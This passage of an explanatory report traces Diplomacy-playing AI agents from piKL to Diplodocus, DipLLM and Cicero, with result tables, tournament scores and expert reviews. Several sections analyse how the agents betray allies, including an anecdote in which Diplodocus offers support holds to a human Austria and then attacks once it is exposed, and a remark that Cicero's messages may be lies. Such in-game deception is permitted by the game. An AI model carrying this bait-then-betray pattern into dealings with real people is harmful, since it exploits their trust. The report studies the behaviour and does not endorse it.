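|---|---|---|
| piKL-hedge, λ = 0.1 | 21.1% | 15.6% |
| piKL-hedge, λ = 0.01 | 44.2% | 29.9% |
| piKL-hedge, λ = 0.001 | 52.7% | 32.9% |
| piKL-hedge, λ = 0.0001 | 49.7% | 31.8% |
| piKL-hedge, λ = 0.00001 | 46.9% | 31.9% |
| Hedge, no penalty | 46.5% | 31.7% |

At λ = 0.1, piKL-hedge predicted human orders about as well as the imitation policy and played much better. Its average score was 21.1%, while another copy of the imitation policy would average 14.3%. Planning had improved predictions of human moves in chess and Go, but it did not in Diplomacy.

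At λ = 0.001, piKL-hedge beat unpenalized search by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy, according to Jacob and colleagues. Their detailed results show a slightly larger gap in score, 52.7% against 46.5%. The standard errors are 1.7 points each, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. As λ fell further, the score moved back towards that of unpenalized search.

The penalty restrains score-seeking but still raised the score. One likely reason is that the six opponents all played the anchor policy, and the penalty moved the simulated players towards it, which made the search better at predicting the opponents. The advantage was smaller in the mixed pool, where piKL-hedge averaged 32.9% and regret matching 31.3%, with standard errors of 0.7 points. Jacob and colleagues conclude that a human anchor allows slightly better play in a group that includes human-like agents. Because all the simulated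 players shared one λ, the experiments cannot separate the benefit of predicting others better from any benefit of playing more like a person.

The researchers also tested piKL-hedge at λ = 0.001 against six SearchBots, using SearchBot's more compute-intensive search settings. piKL-hedge averaged 20.3%, well above an even share. Some of that advantage may come from its newer networks, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

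The setting that played best, λ = 0.001, would do little to restrain a profitable stab. A stab that people make 5% of the time would need to gain only 0.29 points to become as likely as keeping the alliance. The anchor still matters when two actions have nearly equal scores, which may be common in Diplomacy, but even a modest advantage outweighs it. At λ = 0.1, the same stab would need to gain 29 points, but the agent won far less. A designer using one λ for every player therefore had to choose between strong play and keeping the agent close to human habits.

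Jacob and colleagues reported scores and the accuracy of move predictions, but did not test whether piKL made Diplomacy agents better allies. They did not count support orders for other powers, measure how long alliances lasted or record how often agents stabbed allies. The games had no messages, so agents could not make or break promises, and all the opponents were programs.

The accuracy of move predictions can't replace such a count either, because it averages over every unit's order. In the example position, England has ten units, and seizing Brest changes the order for one of them. An agent that wrongly predicted the stab but got the other nine orders right would be 90% accurate on that turn. The researchers also used cross-entropy, which measures how much probability an agent gave to the orders people chose, and λ = 0.1 again matched the imitation policy. This measure, too, averages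 over every unit's order, so a few misjudged betrayals would hardly affect it. Both measures use positions from human games, but an agent playing its own games may create positions and opportunities to stab that seldom arise when people play.

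## 2022: DiL-piKL and the training of Diplodocus

With piKL, a designer had to choose a single λ for all players. A low value made the program strong, but also made it model its opponents as equally focused on maximizing their score. In 2022 Bakhtin and colleagues replaced the single value with a probability distribution over several values. They called this DiL-piKL, short for distributional lambda piKL, and used it both to train Diplodocus and to choose its orders during games.

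### Several types of player

Each value of λ stands for a type of player. A player with a λ of 0.1 mostly plays as people do, while one with a λ of 0.0001 comes close to purely maximizing its score. The program isn't told its opponents' types, so it treats every player as a random draw from the distribution. During games, Diplodocus gives equal probability to λ values of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1.

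The mixture also changes how the program predicts mistakes. Under piKL, an action becomes exponentially less likely as it gets worse, so a low λ gives serious blunders almost no probability. The next table applies the piKL formula to an invented example in which people make a poor move 20% of the time, for three possible losses in expected score.

| Cost of the move | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 or 0.0001 | Average over the four types |
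|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 18% | 8% | Almost 0% | 7% |
| 3 points | 16% | 1% | Almost 0% | 4% |
| 10 points | 8% | 0.001% | Almost 0% | 2% |

A planner that gave every player a λ of 0.01 would predict the ten-point blunder about once in 90,000 such positions, while the mixture predicts it about once in 50. The mixture therefore also allows for an ally who keeps sending support even when guarding its own centres would score better.

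The search is piKL's one-turn lookahead with two changes. In each iteration, the program first draws a λ for each player from the distribution and uses it in the piKL-hedge rule to compute that player's policy. After the last iteration, the program computes its own policy with a fixed, low λ and draws its real orders from it. An action's average score, Q, depends only on what the other players did, so the program can use the same averages for all four types.

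### Diplodocus is only loosely bound by human habits

During the search, Diplodocus models all seven powers, including its own, with the mixture, but it chooses its real orders with a λ of 0.0001. Bakhtin and colleagues justify the difference by arguing that the other players don't know the agent's true type.

On the first turn, the four values are instead 0.01, 0.032, 0.1 and 0.316, and the agent plays at 0.01. This makes its openings more varied and look more like human ones.

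After the first turn, the anchor does very little to stop Diplodocus from betraying an ally. At a λ of 0.0001, a betrayal that people choose 5% of the time needs to score only 0.03 percentage points more than keeping the alliance to become equally likely. On the first turn, it would need to score 2.9 points more.

The position with Belgium and Brest shows how the two parts work together. The assumptions are the same as before, including that people on each side break the alliance 5% of the time. The table gives the probabilities at which no type can improve its penalized score.

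| Type | England attacks Brest | France guards Brest |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.1 | 6% | 7% |
| λ = 0.01 | 27% | 69% |
| λ = 0.001 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| λ = 0.0001 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Average | 58% | 69% |

When everyone had a λ of 0.001, France guarded Brest 99.9% of the time. With the mixture, an agent playing England expects French support 31% of the time, so the stab gains 1.9 points on average, far more than the 0.03 it needs, and the agent attacks Brest almost every time. The simulated France responds to an England that stabs 58% of the time. If it knew that this England nearly always stabs, it would guard Brest 76% of the time.

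With the same low λ, an agent would keep the alliance if its value function rated that option higher. In the earlier illustration, England had 49.4% a year after keeping the alliance and 39.0% a year after the stab. An agent that had learned values like these would keep the alliance almost every time, even if most people would stab. Whether it stabs therefore depends on its forecasts of other players and on its value function, and an error of a tenth of a point could determine its choice when the options are otherwise even.

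Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) remark in *AI Finds A Way* that Diplodocus found strategies that experts considered unusually risky, despite the human data in its training. This is less puzzling given that the human data shaped its predictions of other players' orders much more than it restricted its own.

### What the theorems cover

Bakhtin and colleagues proved two results about DiL-piKL. One extends piKL's regret guarantee to each type of each player, in games with any number of players. Each type's total regret grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of iterations, divided by λ.

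Dividing by λ makes this limit weak for the near-maximizers. With 256 iterations, scores between 0 and 1, and a λ of 0.0001, its main term is about 28,000, though a player could lose at most 256 points over those iterations. For such small values of λ, the theorem gives another limit, which grows with the square root of the number of iterations if the algorithm uses a suitable step size.

The other theorem applies only to two-player zero-sum games, where the policies converge to the unique Bayes–Nash equilibrium of the penalized game. In that equilibrium, each type plays its best response, under the penalty, to the opponent's policy averaged over types. Neither theorem shows that the search finds an equilibrium in seven-player Diplomacy or that its policies suit human partners, so evidence for either claim has to come from games.

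### Self-play with a fixed human anchor

The training method, RL-DiL-piKL, puts this search inside the self-play loop of DORA, the agent that had learned without human games. As in DORA, the value network learns from the scores that the search expects. For a value function stored as a table, the update would be

V(*s*) ← (1 − α)V(*s*) + α[*r* + γ Σ σ(*a*)V(*f*(*s*, *a*))]

Here *s* is the position, *a* is a combination of all seven players' actions, and σ(*a*) is the probability that the search gives to *a*. Playing *a* in *s* leads to the position *f*(*s*, *a*). The reward *r* is any score the players receive immediately, γ discounts later scores, and α sets the size of the update. A neural network approximates this rule, using a sample of combinations.

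Repeating the update makes the value of each position reflect what happens later in the game. If France usually retakes Brest in the training games, the position just after England's stab loses value for England. The search on the turn of the stab then accounts for the retaliation, although it looks only one turn ahead. This works only to the extent that the simulated players retaliate.

The main differences from DORA concern human play:

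- The policy and value networks start as models of human games instead of random networks.
- Every search uses DiL-piKL with the same human anchor, which never changes during training.
- The program picks a random λ from the distribution when it chooses actions in the training games. The policy network also learns to predict the policy of a random type, so it proposes both human-like and score-maximizing actions.

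The researchers also dropped DORA's extra search for rare actions, because the anchor and the mixture of types already gave enough variety.

The researchers trained the anchor network on about 46,000 webDiplomacy games, some with messages and some without. An input specifies which variant the network should imitate. They used only the moves of the higher-rated half of players and excluded orders that the website had entered for players who ran out of time.

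The resulting value function estimates how a position will turn out under strong but human-like play. This matters in positions such as a stalemate line, a chain of units that can hold out indefinitely if the defender gives the right orders every turn. A value function based on pure imitation underrates the defence because it predicts that the defender will eventually make a mistake. Training with DiL-piKL removes many of these predicted mistakes.

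However, the networks' only inputs are the current and previous boards and the latest orders. A betrayal from several years earlier can change the estimate only through its lasting effect on the board.

Bakhtin and colleagues trained two versions of the agent. The training distribution contained λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1 for Diplodocus-Low, and 0.01 and 0.1 for Diplodocus-High. "Low" and "High" refer only to the training. In actual games, both versions use the same search, with the same four types and a λ of 0.0001 for their own orders.

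Any difference in how they treat allies must therefore come from their networks. Low learned its values in games where each player was as likely to play almost purely for score as to imitate people almost exactly. In High's training games, even the less human type had to gain 2.9 points from a stab to make it half the time, if people make that stab 5% of the time. High's value function was therefore trained on players who behaved more like people.

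### Without the penalty, training drifts away from human play

During training, the researchers measured each agent's strength by its average score against six copies of HedgeBot, a program that combines unpenalized search with networks trained on human games. They measured its resemblance to human players by how well its policy network, without search, predicted moves in about 630 human games held back from training.

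Diplodocus-High improved greatly in strength while its predictions stayed accurate. DORA and DNVI did far worse on both measures and moved further from human play as training went on. DNVI did so even though it started from the same kind of human-trained networks as Diplodocus, whereas Diplodocus-High had a penalty that kept its search close to the anchor.

The penalty also had to be used in training to help much. When the researchers added DiL-piKL only during games, to networks trained purely by imitation, it did little or no better than plain hedge. With networks trained by RL-DiL-piKL, it raised scores substantially.

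### Scores against other programs

To compare the agents, the researchers played 1,000 games for each one, filling all seven seats at random from a pool of eight fixed programs plus the agent under test. An even share among seven players is 14.3%, and the standard error is about one percentage point for every agent.

| Agent | Description | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | RL-DiL-piKL, λ of 0.0001 and 0.1 in training | 29% |
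| Diplodocus-High | RL-DiL-piKL, λ of 0.01 and 0.1 in training | 28% |
| DNVI-NPU | Self-play from human networks, with human-like proposals in training | 20% |
| BRBot | Best response to imitation | 18% |
| DNVI | Self-play from human networks | 15% |
| HedgeBot | Human-trained networks with hedge search | 14% |
| DORA | Self-play from random networks | 13% |
| FPPI-2 | DeepMind's best response policy iteration | 9% |
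| SearchBot | The published 2020 agent | 7% |
| SL | DeepMind's imitation agent | 6% |

The last three agents used older published networks, which may explain part of their deficit. Among the other seven, which shared one network design, the two Diplodocus agents were well ahead, and the difference between them is too small to be meaningful.

The pool probably favoured Diplodocus. Five of the eight fixed programs in it used DiL-piKL, so most opponents behaved much like the players modelled in Diplodocus's search. This made a test against people more important.

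### The tournament with people

Bakhtin and colleagues organized 200 games in which one program played against six people. BRBot, DORA and the two versions of Diplodocus played 50 games each. The 62 human participants came from Diplomacy mailing lists and webDiplomacy, and ranged from beginners to experts. They knew that each game contained one program but not which power it played. The organizers paid them by the hour instead of by result, to discourage collusion.

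Players had five minutes per turn. The organizers ended games at random to keep them short without a known last turn. Each game had a 20% chance of ending at the start of each year from 1909 to 1912, and a 40% chance from 1913 on. The players knew these odds, and the agents had trained with them.

A random ending affects when betrayal is the better choice. In the earlier illustration, England scores 45.3% if the game ends right after the stab and 39.0% if it lasts another year. If England keeps the alliance, it scores 39.0% and 49.4% in the same two cases. With a 20% chance of an ending, the stab averages 40.3% and loyalty 47.3%. At 40%, the averages are 41.5% and 45.2%. The stab has the higher average only when the chance exceeds 62%, so under these rules even a late alliance can be worth keeping.

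The contractor who ran the games ended roughly the first 80 earlier than the rules allowed, with too many finishing between 1909 and 1911, until the researchers noticed and corrected the error. The people and agents in those games were planning for longer ones. This may have hurt patient players, but the published scores don't show whether it helped or harmed Diplodocus.

The researchers used Elo ratings to rank the 43 participants (39 people and the four agents) who played at least five games. The ratings adjust for the strength of the opponents and for the power each player received, since France, for example, did better than England. A lead of 400 points means ten times the expected score.

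| Rank | Participant | Elo | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diplodocus-High | 181 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| 2 | Human | 162 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| 3 | Diplodocus-Low | 152 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| 4 | Human | 138 | 22% ± 9% | 7 |
| 5 | Human | 136 | 22% ± 3% | 57 |
| 6 | BRBot | 119 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| 32 | DORA | −20 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

The figures after ± are standard errors. Both Diplodocus agents had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games. One person averaged 35% over two games and another scored 29% in a single game.

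Diplodocus-High's average is about three standard errors above an even share, so it was clearly better than a typical participant. Its lead over the best people is much less certain, and Bakhtin and colleagues say the results don't prove that it is stronger than the top human players or clearly distinguish its performance from BRBot's. The results do show that it played at least at expert level in this group.

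The 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is harder to attribute to luck, and it supports the view that familiarity with human play matters in Diplomacy. Scores alone can't show how much of the gap came from better alliances and how much from better predictions of enemies.

### Why a best response to imitation did worse

BRBot is the most useful comparison for understanding the mixture of types. The researchers trained it to score as well as possible against a model of human play, which is an obvious way to use such a model. In the training games, one player had a λ of zero and only maximized its score, while the other six had a λ so high that they copied the behaviourally cloned policy.

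Bakhtin and colleagues give two reasons why this works less well. People make bad moves less often than the cloned policy does, so BRBot relies on mistakes that human opponents won't make. Training can also tune BRBot's play to peculiarities of the cloned policy that no person shares.

In the Brest position, a planner that best-responds to imitation gives France a 95% chance of sending support, the assumed human average, and so values the stab at 5.9 points. With the mixture, the stab is worth 1.9 points, because some types of France will see the danger and stay at home. A planner using the first estimate would give up more of the alliance's future value for a gain it may not get.

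The value function has a related weakness. It learns from games in which the six other players imitate people in every position, blunders included, so BRBot can undervalue a defence or an alliance that depends on another player giving precise orders.

BRBot trailed Diplodocus by 10 or 11 points in the pool of programs but by only 3 or 4 in the human tournament. The pool consisted mainly of programs that plan, and BRBot's strategy, which is aimed at imitators, works poorly against them. The gap may have been smaller in the tournament because people fall somewhere between planners and imitators, but with standard errors of four points, it could also be due to chance.

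### Later no-press agents

The most direct successor to this work is *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025), an agent made by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, an openly available language model with eight billion parameters, to play without messages. Xu, Chai and colleagues ran piKL-hedge on positions from games played by DipNet, which also served as the anchor. They then trained the language model to reproduce the choices that the search favoured, so it could play without searching.

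The target policy is

π(*a*) ∝ exp(β ln τ(*a*) + Q(*a*))

As in piKL, an action is likely if people often choose it or if it scores well. Here β is the weight of the human anchor, not the distribution over types, and the researchers set it to 0.1. The printed formula leaves out piKL's division by λ, so 0.1 isn't directly comparable with the λ values above.

A complete set of orders has too many possible combinations for a language model to choose from in one step. DipLLM instead picks an order for one unit at a time, taking into account the orders it has already given. Xu and colleagues define the value of a unit's order by summing over everything the remaining units might do:

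Q*ᵈ* = ln Σ exp(Q(*a*) + β ln τ(*a*))

The sum runs over all complete actions that contain the orders chosen so far. The researchers proved that picking orders one by one with these values gives exactly the target policy for complete actions. Computing the full sum would take too long, so in training they replaced it with a lower bound, the value of Q + β ln τ for one complete action that the search sampled.

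In fine-tuning, each example counts in proportion to exp(Q*ᵈ*), so the model learns most from the highest-valued orders. The agent needed both the division into units and the fine-tuning. Against six DipNets, the full agent averaged 29.4%. It averaged 9.9% without fine-tuning, and 0.8% when the fine-tuned model chose all its orders at once.

Xu and colleagues then compared DipLLM with four earlier agents, including Cicero playing without messages. One agent faced six copies of another, and no agent used search during the games.

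| Agent | Average score | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| DipLLM | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| Cicero | 20.8% | 20.5% |
| DNVI | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DORA | 5.7% | 4.7% |
| DipNet | 1.8% | 1.1% |

The researchers put DipLLM's training data at 1.5% of Cicero's, though they estimated Cicero's from its hardware use. Because search is central to Cicero, they also ran games in which Cicero could search and DipLLM could not. DipLLM still won more than one seventh of its games against six Ciceros. In a pool with the general-purpose models o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, it averaged 60.7%, and none of the others exceeded 16.3%.

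DipLLM never played Diplodocus or people, so its rank among no-press agents is unknown. In one game that the paper describes in detail, DipLLM, playing England, pins down French armies with a feint and sends its fleets around them. France was already an enemy, so this was deception in war and not a stab. Xu and colleagues did not measure how often DipLLM supported other powers or turned on them. DipLLM's target policy depends on the human anchor, but DipLLM learned that policy from the games of DipNet, which was a less helpful partner than people are.

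Other recent work has mostly moved to games with messages and stopped anchoring agents to human play. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model that builds a library of reusable skills from its own games. Against GPT-5.4, it held an average of 2.96 supply centres, about as many as most powers start with. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains language models on Diplomacy with negotiation to study how their behaviour changes during training.

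## How Diplodocus made and dropped alliances

Diplodocus scored better than nearly everyone it played, but its scores don't show how it treated its allies. The evidence on that is more limited and consists of what the program's design implies, a review by three expert players, and one opponent's recollections.

### What carries over to the next turn

A person can decide to keep an alliance for three more years and hold to that decision when a tempting attack comes up. Diplodocus has nowhere to store such a decision. Each turn it runs its one-turn lookahead from the new position, submits its orders and discards the search. An alliance lasts only if every new search favours it again, and the search can draw on four things:

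- The units stay where the last turn left them. If England's fleets are in the far north and France's armies are on the German border, neither can attack the other quickly, so a stab scores badly.
- The networks' inputs include the previous board and the orders since then, in an encoding that Bakhtin and colleagues took from Gray and colleagues. A support hold from autumn 1903 is still in the inputs in spring 1904, along with the winter's builds. By autumn 1904 it is gone.
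- The anchor predicts what people do in such a position after such orders. If they usually return a favour, the more human-like of the simulated allies will too.
- The value function estimates what the rest of the game is worth after a kept alliance and after a stab.

Other inputs give the season, the year and the scoring rule, but none indicate who the players are or how long two of them have cooperated. The length of cooperation would be useful to include, because long friendships were less likely to break than new ones in the human games that Niculae and colleagues studied. A network with these inputs can account for an alliance's age only when it is visible on the board, for example when both sides have left their shared border empty.

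Bakhtin and colleagues did not test how re-planning affects alliances, but the design of Diplodocus suggests that small errors in its estimates can make a mistaken stab likely over several turns. After the first turn, Diplodocus plays at a λ of 0.0001, so it nearly always takes whichever option has the higher estimate. Suppose that keeping an alliance is worth one percentage point more than a stab, and that each turn's estimate of the difference has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The agent would then stab by mistake on 16% of turns. Over ten turns, if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one stab would be 82%. If the alliance were worth two points more than the stab, the agent would stab by mistake on 2% of turns, and the ten-turn chance would be 21%.

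A player who decided once and kept to that decision would face only the one-turn risk. Successive positions are similar, so the errors probably are too, and the real risk should lie somewhere in between.

An agent that re-plans every turn can still play consistently, because it will arrive at the same plan again if the position keeps favouring it. SearchBot also started afresh each turn, and the champion Andrew Goff criticized its changes of plan when it played Italy. But he praised it as England for passing up several chances to attack Russia, and as Austria for a stab that came as soon as an outright win was possible.

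### Which costs of a stab the program can foresee

Some retaliation benefits the player who retaliates, such as France retaking Brest. Even a simulated France that only maximizes its score will do this, so the value function can learn to account for it.

A victim may also retaliate even when making peace would score better. Only the anchor lets the program forecast this kind of revenge. In an invented example, people attack their betrayer 60% of the time on the turn after a stab, although peace would earn them two more points. The piKL formula gives the following probabilities.

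| Player | Probability of revenge |
|---|---|
| People (assumed) | 60% |
| Simulated victim in Diplodocus-High's training | 36% |
| Simulated victim in Diplodocus-Low's training | 28% |
| Simulated victim in either version's search during a game | 18% |
| Simulated victim with no human anchor, as in DORA's training | Almost 0% |

The anchor makes Diplodocus predict some revenge where a pure score maximizer would predict none. But in this example, the rate it predicts during a game is less than a third of the true rate, because two of the four types it assumes would never give up two points for revenge.

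Lasting grudges are even harder to foresee. Suppose England stabs France in autumn 1903, France makes peace a year later, and the French player privately decides never to support England again. From then on, the networks' inputs may be the same as if the two had never quarreled. The value function will then evaluate England's position as if France might still help.

The training games contained no lasting grudges for Diplodocus to learn from, because every simulated player chose its orders using the same short record. A simulated France could treat England as an enemy only while the latest orders or the board gave it a reason. The anchor comes from human games, where people do hold grudges, but it can reproduce them only as an average over positions that look alike.

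The value function may also overestimate the agent's loyalty. It learned the value of friendly positions from training games in which many of the players came close to imitating people. In real games the agent plays almost purely for score, so it will drop an ally more readily than the value function predicts. If so, it may use orders to win a neighbour's trust and then attack before it has benefited from that trust.

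### Three experts judge the agents as allies

Bakhtin and colleagues kept players anonymous in the 2022 tournament so that people wouldn't join forces against the program. Anonymity also kept players from using their opponents' reputations to decide whom to trust, so the researchers asked three Diplomacy experts to look at how each agent played.

Each expert received 28 games, seven from each of the four agents, with the agent playing a different power in each of its seven games. No two experts saw the same games, and neither the usernames nor the dates revealed which agent was playing. The experts described each agent's strength and ability to cooperate, and compared the agents. The table summarizes their comments on cooperation.

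| Agent | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | Pretty good | Poor | Good |
| Diplodocus-High | Weak | Very strong in one game, self-defeating in others | Good |
| BRBot | Capable, but signals to everyone | Poor | Poor |
| DORA | Tries, but misjudges people | Poor | Middling to poor |
| Preferred partner | Diplodocus-Low | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-Low |

All three experts would most like to cooperate with a Diplodocus agent, as Bakhtin and colleagues report, but they disagreed sharply about the two versions. Expert 1 least wanted to work with Diplodocus-High, and Expert 2 thought Diplodocus-Low was very weak.

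Expert 1 liked Low's efforts to help other players, especially as Russia. Low sent friendly signals and coordinated its units with theirs in a way this expert found effective and humanlike. But it seemed to reassess its alliances every turn, and in the games as Russia and Italy, it sometimes undid its own signalling and support before it could benefit from them. Expert 1 also found it fairly predictable what would make Low change sides, and thought an opponent might exploit that.

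Expert 3 had no such complaint. In the games this expert saw, Low generally chose the right allies, built units that made its intentions clear, and matched its support orders to its allies' moves. Expert 2, by contrast, thought that Low rarely gave support when it would have helped and often gave support that meant nothing. In the first autumn, for instance, Low, playing Germany, supported an English move into the Skagerrak, the sea between Denmark and Norway. Expert 2 also thought that Low often abandoned its own position for doubtful ventures elsewhere.

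Low had a habit of undoing its own signals, but none of the experts reported this in High. A value function that overestimates how loyal the agent will be could explain Low's habit. But High should then have the same fault, and probably a worse one, because its training games had more human-like players and it plays at the same low λ.

The experts' complaints about High were different. Expert 2 was impressed that High let weak allies survive even when its units were next to supply centres it could easily have taken from them. Expert 2 rated its cooperation as Turkey very highly, but said that in other games it picked fights with every other power. Expert 1 thought High put little effort into cooperation and was mostly out for itself. As France, it seemed to accept that a neighbour was attacking it and fought on.

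Expert 3 thought High was good at forming alliances but bad at giving up on them. After a player declined an alliance, High often kept proposing it, sometimes to a neighbour who was attacking High. This is surprising in a program that makes a new plan every turn, but the short record may explain it. If the position still favours an alliance with Austria, each new search will propose one again, even if Austria has already refused five times, because the inputs don't include those refusals.

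The experts agreed more about the other two agents. BRBot, which the researchers trained to exploit imitators, sent some excellent signals. As Russia, it pulled an army back from Warsaw to Moscow in the first autumn, which Expert 1 called exceptional. But as Turkey, it supported a convoy into Smyrna, one of its own home centres, and other players attacked it. Expert 1 considered its friendliness superficial because it signalled to every power and still stabbed when it had the chance.

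According to Expert 1, DORA also tried to signal but did not account for people who would rather take revenge than play the best move. As Turkey, it repeatedly seemed to expect that Russia would not attack, and as France it attacked Italy, its only ally. Expert 3 noted that it attacked too many players at once without considering that they would turn against it. DORA had learned only from games among score maximizers, so one would expect these mistakes if its forecasts never included players who would sacrifice score for revenge.

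### What Low and High show about anchor strength

The expert review doesn't clearly show how the strength of the anchor affected alliances. Low, which trained with a weaker anchor, changed allies too often, while High, which trained with a stronger one, spared its weak allies. But the experts disagreed about which agent cooperated better. Expert 1 preferred Low, Expert 2 preferred High, and Expert 3 rated both as good. Two of the three would rather have had Low as a partner, although two of the three also thought High was more human-like.

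Even a unanimous verdict from three experts would have been weak evidence, because three people choosing between the two versions by coin toss would all agree a quarter of the time. The experts also saw different games, so it is unclear whether they disagreed about the agents or saw games in which the agents played unusually well or badly. Several of their comments are based on a single game.

The comparison also does not test the effect of a stronger or weaker penalty at the moment of choice, because both versions played at the same λ. With λ at 0.0001, the penalty could hardly have protected High's weak allies. If a stab had scored one point more than restraint, the penalty would have prevented it only if people made that stab less than once in about 10⁴³ such positions.

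High may have spared its ally for either of two reasons. Its value function may have scored the ally's survival above the extra centres, perhaps because human-like players in training made good use of such allies. Or its search may never have considered the stab, since it examines at most 30 actions per player, all proposed by a policy network that had learned from players who rarely strayed far from human habits. Both would produce the same orders, so the orders alone cannot show whether High rejected the stab or overlooked it.

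Random variation in training is another possible cause. Only one trained version of each agent played in the tournament, and earlier work with DORA had shown that two runs of the same method can settle on different conventions. The fixed human anchor probably reduces such differences, but Bakhtin and colleagues did not measure by how much.

A better test would keep the networks fixed, vary the λ that the agent uses for its own orders, and count how often it attacks players it has exchanged support with. The paper gives no such count for any of its agents. The test would take many games. Researchers would need about 290 alliances per agent, or nearly six from each of its 50 tournament games, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a betrayal rate of 20% from one of 30% at the usual 5% significance level.

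### An opponent's account

Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, played against Diplodocus in more than one tournament. Hood (2022), in *Zijlstra in Ridiculous Dip Game*, describes a video series in which he and another commentator analysed games from Meta's no-press tournament, including one that Zijlstra played as England. Dharna and colleagues published Zijlstra's account of Diplodocus as an ally in their August 2026 collection of surprising AI behaviour.

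Zijlstra was struck by how much Diplodocus would risk for an alliance. As Germany, which usually relies on armies, Diplodocus built mostly fleets early in the game and sent them to Scandinavia. This left its western border weak, so the strategy depended on France not attacking. Most French players didn't, because they saw no threat in a naval Germany. Zijlstra said experienced players learn to wait until they know who is friendly. Diplodocus committed itself at once, which also gave its preferred ally a reason to cooperate.

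Diplodocus stores no commitments, but the fleets it built as Germany partly served the purpose of a promise to France. Fleets stay on the board for years, and a German fleet in the Baltic can't move into Burgundy. Building one made a later attack on France less profitable, so Diplodocus's future searches were more likely to leave France alone. This is an inference from the design, and the program may have built fleets simply because Scandinavia was easy to take.

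The human anchor has little influence on Diplodocus after the first turn and didn't rule out such builds. Before 2022, Goff had already seen SearchBot build two fleets as Germany, and called it extremely aggressive but a good signal in a game without messages.

Dharna and colleagues think the strategy reflects a different attitude to risk, since an agent that maximizes its expected score will accept an occasional disaster, while people keep a margin of safety. Consistent with this, Zijlstra suspected that experienced players, himself included, could raise their average score by copying Diplodocus, but he disliked the thought of throwing away a good game. He now uses a milder version, seeking an early alliance with France when he plays Germany.

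In another game, Diplodocus played Italy and Zijlstra played Austria. Early on, an Italian unit moved into one of Austria's home centres, which players in no-press games often take as an act of war. Italy then built two fleets, which threaten Austria less than armies would because two of Austria's three home centres are inland, and repeatedly gave Austrian units support holds they didn't need. Zijlstra took these orders as an offer to work together. He began to cooperate and left himself slightly open, and Diplodocus immediately launched what Zijlstra called a "crippling attack".

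Diplodocus stored no plan to attack later, and a series of separate choices could have produced these orders. They look like a trap to the player who is attacked, and a person who played this way could well have planned the attack while offering support. Suppose that while Austria guards its border, supporting it is worth 18% to Italy and attacking it is worth 16%. Once the border is open, the values are 19% and 22%. A program that chooses the higher value each turn will support Austria while the border is guarded and attack on the turn it opens.

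The start of the game also fits separate choices better than a long deception, since a player who wanted Austria's trust would be unlikely to begin by moving into one of its home centres. SearchBot attacked Austria on and off in a similar pattern. But a player could also have attacked first, failed, and only then decided to deceive Austria.

Looking only one turn ahead doesn't rule out deception either. The 18% in the example is an estimate of everything that follows, possibly including the chance that Austria will relax and expose itself. In self-play, a simulated Austria that has just received support holds may leave its border open, as people sometimes do. If Italy then profits from attacking, the value function will learn to rate the earlier position more highly for Italy, and the search will favour support holds partly because they lead to successful stabs. The support would then work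 as bait even though the program never stored an intention to attack.

We can't tell from Zijlstra's account which of these happened. He gave it more than four years after the 2022 tournament, without the full orders or the program's estimates, and he didn't specify whether he was playing against Low or High. Dharna and colleagues had asked for stories in which AI surprised people, so we can't use one such game to estimate how often Diplodocus did this.

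Someone with the networks and the game's orders could return to a turn when Italy gave a support hold and simulate the rest of the game many times with Italy forbidden to attack Austria. If the support hold no longer scored better than Italy's other options, its value had come from the attack it made possible. If it still scored better, peace with Austria was reason enough to give it.

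## 2022: Cicero lets negotiation change the plan

Diplodocus predicted a neighbour's next move from only the board and the latest orders. Cicero, which Meta AI announced in November 2022, also uses the neighbour's messages. It combines a 2.7-billion-parameter language model with a planner that uses DiL-piKL, Diplodocus's search algorithm, which models several types of player. The planner chooses the orders, and the language model writes messages to go with them.

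Messages influence Cicero's orders through the anchor policy, a network that Bakhtin and colleagues trained to predict people's orders from their conversations and the board. Their webDiplomacy data included 40,408 games with nearly 13 million messages. If France has just agreed to support an attack on Belgium, the network will usually give that support order a higher probability, because people tend to do what they agree to do.

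The network's input covers the conversations of one player at a time. When Cicero plays England, the input includes France's messages to England but not France's messages to Germany. It also includes messages from earlier turns, and the whole input is limited to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). A refusal or an accusation can therefore affect Cicero's forecasts even after the board no longer reflects it.

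### From a conversation to a set of orders

Cicero plans a turn in four steps:

1. It collects candidate actions for every player. It draws 30 from the anchor and up to 1,024 from a faster policy that came out of self-play and ignores messages. It keeps the 30 most probable of the self-play actions, pools them with the anchor's 30, and retains the 35 that have the highest probability under the anchor.
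2. It predicts each of the other six players separately. For France, say, it runs DiL-piKL for 256 iterations with only itself and France as planners, and anchors both to a policy that reflects their shared conversation. The self-play policy supplies orders for the other five players, and the value function scores the results.
3. It combines the six predictions into one forecast of what everybody else will do, adjusting for deals that it cannot see.
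4. It chooses its own orders. For each candidate action *a*, it adds the expected score against that forecast, u(*a*), to λ ln τ(*a*), where τ(*a*) is the action's probability under the anchor and λ is 0.003. It plays the action with the highest total.

Step 2 works in pairs because messages are private. In a single search with all seven players, everyone would react to everything Cicero had discussed with anyone. If Cicero, playing Italy, tells Austria it will move to Venice, a simulated France should not be able to prepare for that.

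A lie changes the anchor just as a sincere message does, because Cicero has no step that classifies messages as honest or deceptive. The search protects Cicero by also evaluating whether the other player would gain by doing something else.

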